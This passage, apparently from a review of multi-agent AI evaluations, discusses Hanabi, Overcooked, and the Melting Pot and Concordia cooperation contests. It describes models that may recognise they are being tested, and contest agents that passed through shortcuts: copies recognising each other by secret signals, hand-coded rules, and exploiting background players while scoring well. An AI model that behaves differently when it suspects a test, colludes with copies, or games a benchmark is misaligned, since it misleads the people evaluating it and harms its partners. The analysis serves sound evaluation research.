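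Perrault and Wilder's repeated-evaluation setting can't isolate the effect of test recognition, because the prompt also tells the model that its reward is its own credits. That instruction alone could explain why two of the models became more selfish. In the collective-risk game, a stated selfish goal similarly almost stopped some models from giving when the risk was zero. Two more versions of the prompt would separate the effect of recognising a test from that of the reward instruction.

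| | Evaluation not mentioned | Model told it is in an evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| No stated reward | The existing baseline | Would test recognition alone |
| Reward is the model's own credits | Would test the goal alone | The existing repeated evaluation |

Some models will suspect a test even in the left-hand column, which would make the effect of recognition look smaller than it is. Researchers could reduce this by lowering test awareness inside the model, as in the experiments on harmful tasks, without changing the prompt or the payoffs.

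## Cooperation with unfamiliar partners: Melting Pot and Concordia

Many of the games discussed so far paired a model with a copy of itself or with a partner that follows a simple rule. A deployed agent will also meet capable but unfamiliar partners, including people and other companies' agents. Self-play is a poor guide to how well it will work with them, because agents that learn by playing with copies of themselves can develop conventions that nobody else knows.

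### Conventions that only copies share

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players build five coloured stacks of cards in order from 1 to 5, for up to 25 points. Players can see everyone's cards except their own, so they rely on hints from each other. A hint may only point out the cards of one colour or one number in another player's hand, but agents that train together often give hints a second meaning. *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi* (2020) describes agents that learned to use colour hints as arbitrary instructions to play or discard the card in a certain position. For example, "red" might mean "play your second card", whatever colour that card is.

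In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), Nolan Bard and others tested how such agents play with unfamiliar partners. According to *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (2019), these agents scored 20 to 22 points with copies of themselves, but no more than 5 with agents trained separately. The scoring exaggerates the drop, because a team that makes three wrong plays gets 0 for the whole game.

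Chance alone can produce incompatible conventions. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) ran the same learning program 30 times on a tiny version of Hanabi, changing only the random starting point, and the runs did not all settle on the same convention.

A low score with a stranger doesn't necessarily show that an agent reasons badly about others, since nobody could guess that a partner uses "red" to mean "play your second card". Bard and others therefore recommended showing the tested agent ten games that its future partners had played among themselves. An agent that can work out a partner's intentions should be able to learn the code from those games. In games with three or more players, they recommended filling all the other seats with copies of one held-out agent. Otherwise two strangers might fail to understand each other, and their failure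 would count partly against the tested agent.

Overcooked, a video game in which cooks prepare orders against the clock, became a standard test after Micah Carroll and others adapted it in 2019. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes one kitchen where the two players must avoid blocking each other and another where an efficient plan is to pass onions across a central counter. An agent that has learned to wait at the counter is little help to a partner who carries the onions around it instead.

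The usual remedy was to train an agent with many different partners. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents trained this way generally did better with people than self-play agents did, but that small changes to the kitchen could make them fail. Jha and colleagues instead kept one partner and changed the environment.

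In a simple grid game, a red player and a blue player start on opposite sides and earn points only while they stand on different green squares, one above them and one below. Two copies of an agent trained together on this grid might learn that red goes up and blue goes down, while another pair might learn the opposite. If each convention is equally common, players from separate training runs will head for the same square about half the time.

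Jha and colleagues moved the players and the squares at the start of every training game, so a rule like "red goes up" no longer worked. Their agents trained only with copies of themselves. But when paired with partners from other training runs on a layout none of them had seen, they scored 0.931, compared with 0.955 for a perfect player. They also outscored agents that had trained with varied partners on that layout.

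The result suggests that private conventions arise partly because the environment never changes. "Red goes up" resembles the rule that Geirhos and colleagues' network learned for stars and moons. That rule worked only because the shapes always appeared in the same places.

The researchers then built a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ different Overcooked kitchens. In a study with people, agents trained on these kitchens outscored agents trained with varied partners, and people rated them better to cooperate with than any of the other agents. This is stronger evidence than the grid result, because the other training runs in the grid test had all used the same learning method. However, players in Overcooked and Hanabi share the same goal, so neither game can show whether an agent will stand up to a partner who takes advantage of it.

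### Familiar games, new partners

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán et al., 2021) introduced Melting Pot, which includes many games in which the players' interests conflict. In Clean Up, for example, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, but players earn points only by eating apples.

Each test scenario combines a "substrate" (the physical game, including its map and rules) with a "background population" of other players. The tested agents may train in the substrate for as long as their developers like, but they never meet the background population in training. Because the map stays the same, the researchers can attribute an agent's difficulties to its new partners.

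Melting Pot tests agents as residents, who form the majority of players, and as visitors, who form the minority. In a third arrangement, every player uses the same policy. Leibo and colleagues explain the need for different mixtures with the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. The company doesn't know whether its cars will be rare on the road or outnumber all the others, so they have to drive safely in both situations.

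| Arrangement | Example | What it can reveal | How an agent could pass without the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | A few free riders join a group of tested agents in Clean Up | Whether the group's cooperation survives contact with strangers | Recognise copies by a secret signal and help only them |
| Visitor | A tested agent joins players who all plant green berries | Whether the agent notices the local custom and adapts | Always plant green |
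| Everyone the same | All players in Clean Up are copies | What happens if everybody behaves like this agent | Use any convention that copies share |

A matched pair of scenarios can expose the second shortcut. The organisers of a 2023 contest wrote two scenarios for a berry-growing game, one in which the residents plant green berries and one in which they plant red. An agent that always plants red fits in with only one group, so an agent has to do well with both to show that it has noticed the custom.

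Leibo and colleagues also found that agents trained to maximise the group's total reward were often less robust to new partners than agents trained to maximise their own reward. This may be because an agent whose training partners all worked for the group never had to learn to protect itself.

### The 2023 Melting Pot contest

Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) report on this contest in *Melting Pot Contest*. It used four of the games. In one, players grow berries, and in another, they clean a river. In the third, they collect coloured resources that determine whether they cooperate or defect when they meet. In the fourth, they claim walls and can remove one another from the game.

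A team's score depended on the average reward of its own agents. According to AIcrowd, which hosted the contest, 0 represented the worst existing baseline agent in a scenario and 1 represented the best.

| Phase | Scenarios | Teams | Teams above the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public ones | 73 | 8 |
| Practice | 12 of the 51 held-out ones | 23 | 8 |
| Final | All 51 held-out ones | 23 | 8 |

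In each phase, eight teams beat the best baseline, but they may not have been the same eight teams. The counts also don't show how much any team's score changed on the held-out scenarios.

The practice phase also made the final test less independent. For ten days, teams could submit two entries a day and see their scores on 12 scenarios that were also in the final test. They couldn't look at the scenarios, but a team could get up to 20 rounds of feedback on nearly a quarter of the test and adjust its agents after each round.

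The winning team wrote a separate set of rules for each game and used no machine learning in its agents. In Clean Up, its agents walk to the west wall and line up. At step 35, the two closest to the water become cleaners and the rest become harvesters. In the game about claiming walls, each agent starts with a fixed sequence of turns and beam shots. If a neighbour doesn't do the same, the agent treats it as a stranger and tries to attack it if it's within reach.

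The opening sequence is a private convention, like the colour hints in Hanabi, but the test was designed to reward agents that do well with strangers. The sequence helps because many scenarios include several copies of the submitted agent, and only the copies' rewards count towards the score.

Trivedi and colleagues describe the methods of five leading teams in detail. Two teams relied on hand-written rules, and a third combined learning with prepared strategies. The other two trained their agents by reinforcement learning but designed rewards for each game. Four of the five had at least one entry that planted or favoured red berries by design, so that entry could not adapt when the local custom was green. The fifth team meant its agents to recognise one another by turning blue, an unpopular colour, but it mixed up the colour codes.

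Trivedi and colleagues found that when the agents in a team's entry earned a lot, the background players often earned little, especially if the team used hand-written rules. In one scenario, the background players start cleaning the river once they see somebody else do it. One group of agents lined up to identify one another, cleaned just enough to get the background players started, and then only ate apples.

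The organisers define cooperative intelligence as achieving one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, but the score measured only how well agents achieved their own goals. Suppose five copies of an agent play with two strangers. If the copies take everything and get 10 points each, the group's total is 50. If all seven players share and get 8 points each, the total is 56. The contest would rank the first result higher because it counted only the copies' average score.

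The top two teams also did very well in some games and very badly in others. Trivedi and colleagues suggest that ranking teams game by game would have prevented this, and that reporting several measures of welfare would have discouraged antisocial play. They add that the held-out scenarios may have been more like the public ones than expected.

### Estimating cooperative skill from the scores

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, tried to separate cooperative skill from other reasons for a high score. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the social demands it made, such as reciprocity or following a convention. Tešić and colleagues used seven of these demands and estimated two kinds of quantity for each entry. One, θⱼ, is the entry's ability to meet demand j. The other, ρ, is a "base chance" that applies whenever a demand is absent. The expected score in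 a scenario is

Λ = Πⱼ [(1 − δⱼ)ρ + δⱼθⱼ]

where δⱼ is 1 if the scenario makes demand j and 0 if it doesn't, and Π means that the seven terms are multiplied together.

The high-scoring entries had high base chances, but some lower-scoring entries had higher estimates for reciprocity and convention following. Tešić and colleagues conclude that the leading entries may have gained much of their advantage in situations where cooperation wasn't needed.

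The formula makes the first finding likely whatever the cause. If a scenario makes only one of the seven demands, the expected score is ρ⁶θ, which is 0.74θ when ρ is 0.95 and 0.38θ when ρ is 0.85. Because ρ is multiplied in six times and θ once, any entry that does well overall will tend to get a high ρ, even if it did well by cooperating.

The finding about reciprocity and conventions is more informative, because it compares entries on particular demands. But some of these demands appear in only a few scenarios, so the estimates can be imprecise. Tešić and colleagues also dropped every demand that was not associated with lower scores. The winner's published rules and the low rewards of the background players are better evidence that a high score didn't require cooperative competence.

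### The Concordia contest

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2024 successor contest, which used language models. The contest ran in Concordia, a text simulation in which each agent reads a description of its situation and writes what it wants to do. A "game master" then decides what happens and tells the agents.

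All the agents ran on the same model, Google's Gemma 2 9B, so no team could win just by paying for a better one. The 25 teams competed by writing scaffolding, the code that manages an agent's memory, does calculations and determines what to ask the model. Each agent also received a life history that its developers had not seen, so the scaffolding had to suit many different characters.

The contest had five settings. Before it began, the organisers tagged each setting with the skills they thought it would require, so the results could not influence the tags.

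| Setting | What the characters must do | Skill tags |
|---|---|---|
| Pub Coordination | Agree on a pub, though they prefer different ones and some close unexpectedly | Coordination, persuasion, hidden information, social networks |
| Haggling | Settle on a price for fruit | Negotiation, calculation |
| Labor Collective Action | Decide whether to strike, which raises wages only if enough workers join | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation |
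| State Formation | Form an alliance between two villages against raiders and satisfy the villagers | Negotiation, persuasion |
| Reality Show | Talk, then play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation, convention following |

During development, the teams tested their agents on public scenarios with background characters written by the organisers. The evaluation used 14 held-out scenarios, which varied in time, place and number of players. Agents again appeared both as residents and as visitors. Most background characters were open to cooperation, but the organisers added some who were not, to see whether agents would avoid being exploited.

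Agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0, the lowest possible score in a scenario, to 1, the highest. The average varied greatly between scenarios and came close to 0.9 in one. The overall average does not measure the share of opportunities for cooperation that agents took. The highest possible score may depend on what the partners do, and the contest had no human players to show what a good score would be.

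Comparison with the "rational agent" baseline is easier to interpret, because the baseline ran on the same model and in the same scenarios as the entries. Only five entries did clearly better than this baseline. Most did about as well or significantly worse, so most of the teams' scaffolding did not help Gemma cooperate with strangers.

### When the partners change again

The five highest-rated entries and the rational agent then played one another. Smith and colleagues ranked them mainly by Elo, the rating system used in chess, and checked the results with three voting methods that combine pairwise comparisons.

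| Entry | Elo rank among 26 in the evaluation | Elo rank in the final six | Rank in the final six by all three voting methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| fluffyagent | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| super_agent | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| taehun_cgcal | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| loss_aversion_agent | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Rational agent | 16 | 5 | 6 |

The entry that led the evaluation ranked last by Elo in the final, below the baseline. It had a set of "expert" personalities and chose one to counter the other players. The overall winner looked for common ground between the other agents while considering its own expected profit.

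The top five entries were only 26 Elo points apart in the evaluation. On the usual Elo scale, a player with a lead of that size should win about 54% of the time, so the order of these entries was not secure. It is therefore weak evidence that the first strategy suited the organisers' characters and the second suited other teams' agents. In the final, 128 points separated the first and last entries, which corresponds to a win rate of about 68%.

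Two entries tried to recognise copies of themselves, as the Melting Pot winner had done. One looked for clones to cooperate with, and the other changed its strategy depending on whether it had found "colluders". They finished 20th and 23rd by Elo, below the baseline. Recognising copies wasn't enough to do well, but these results don't show that it was a bad idea, because the two entries differed from the others in many ways.

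The partners in the final were unfamiliar only in a limited sense, because other teams had written their scaffolding but every agent ran on Gemma 2 9B. Agents that share a model may also share habits, such as which of two arbitrary options they tend to choose. Their success together could therefore overstate how well an agent would do with partners that run on a different model. In the collective-risk game, replacing one of six Gemini agents with a Qwen agent made most groups miss the target.

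### What the skill tags showed

Smith and colleagues used the tags to estimate which skills the agents lacked. Five tags were each associated with a drop of ten to twenty percentage points in the average agent's expected score: persuasion, convention following, negotiation, coordination and discouraging antisocial behaviour. Persuasion also best distinguished the top entries from the rational agent.

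Smith and colleagues say that scores should fall in this way if the scenarios test the skills they are meant to test. This is more convincing because the tags were fixed in advance, so the organisers couldn't choose them to fit the results. But a scenario can be hard for reasons unrelated to its tags.

The tags also overlap too much to separate the skills. If every scenario carries the tags listed for its setting, coordination, hidden information and social networks all appear only in Pub Coordination, so a low score there can't show which of the three caused it. Persuasion appears in every setting except Haggling, so its estimated effect depends heavily on how hard Haggling was. Five settings can't determine the separate effects of eight tags without further assumptions.

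Matched scenarios would solve this problem. For example, two versions of Pub Coordination could differ only in whether the agent's friends are already willing to go to the pub that suits the group best or start out preferring a different one. An agent that does well only when its friends are already willing probably has difficulty with persuasion.

### Lower scores in the evaluation

Several participants reported that their agents scored much higher in development than in the evaluation. Smith and colleagues say this may mean the agents were overfitted to particular scenarios, in which case the results wouldn't show the limit of what language models could do.

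Overfitting is plausible because teams could submit an agent once a day, read its score and revise it. The contest received 878 submission attempts. Many teams also watched the public leaderboard and adjusted their strategies to match the leaders.

But the evaluation differed from development in other ways. It included uncooperative characters, who could lower an agent's score even if its developers had never tuned it to the public scenarios. In a survey after the contest, participants complained that the organisers had changed the evaluation model partway through, which disrupted their earlier comparisons.

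Researchers could test these explanations by running the final agents with the old characters in new settings, and with new characters in the old settings. If scores fell only with the new characters, the agents might have adapted to the old ones, or the new ones might be harder to work with. Running the rational agent under the same conditions would help distinguish these two possibilities, because nobody tuned it during the contest. Its score should fall about as much as the others' if the new characters are harder to work with, and less if the other agents had adapted to the old ones.

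The low scores may also reflect the limits of Gemma 2 9B. Smith and colleagues report that models sometimes failed to produce any meaningful output. Participants said that agents promised one thing, did another, and had difficulty inferring what others intended.

Using the same model for every team makes the comparison between teams fairer, but the average score also depends on that model. The agents' mean score of 0.426 was obtained with Gemma, a 9-billion-parameter model from 2024, so it is little evidence of what stronger models can do. Determining how much of the shortfall came from Gemma would require running the same scaffolding on several models.

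### What a new scenario leaves unchanged

A held-out scenario can expose a shortcut only if it breaks the shortcut's cue. The Melting Pot organisers changed the number and type of background players but deliberately kept each map the same. A rule about lining up at the west wall therefore worked just as well in the held-out scenarios as in the public ones. Jha and colleagues' training varied the physical layout instead, which would break such a rule. A test that changed both the map and the partners would be harder to pass with fixed rules, but if an agent failed it, researchers would need to test each change separately to find out which one caused the failure.

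Designers must also decide what counts as cooperation. Smith and colleagues classified the strategies in each setting as cooperative or uncooperative, and built the settings so that agents would usually earn more by cooperating. This allows scoring without a general theory of welfare, but the scores depend on whose point of view the designers took. In the labour setting, workers cooperate by striking together to pressure their boss. Sellers who agree to keep prices high are also cooperating with one another, at their customers' expense. A score for cooperation within a group should therefore come with a measure of how everyone else fared, as Leibo and colleagues proposed for the background players when they introduced Melting Pot.

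Scenarios also stop being held out once their designers publish them. Trivedi and colleagues planned to release all the Melting Pot scenarios, including the 51 from the final test, and the Concordia scenarios are public. Publication lets other researchers check the results and compare new agents with old ones, but it also lets developers tune their agents to the scenarios, just as they can train a model on altered false-belief stories.

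New partners are easier to supply than new games. Leibo and colleagues point out that one agent's behaviour is part of another agent's environment, so every new agent creates new tests for the others. A contest can therefore supply new partners by having its entrants play one another, as the Concordia final did. Organisers could also make the partners less alike by running them on different models and keeping some agents private for the next contest.
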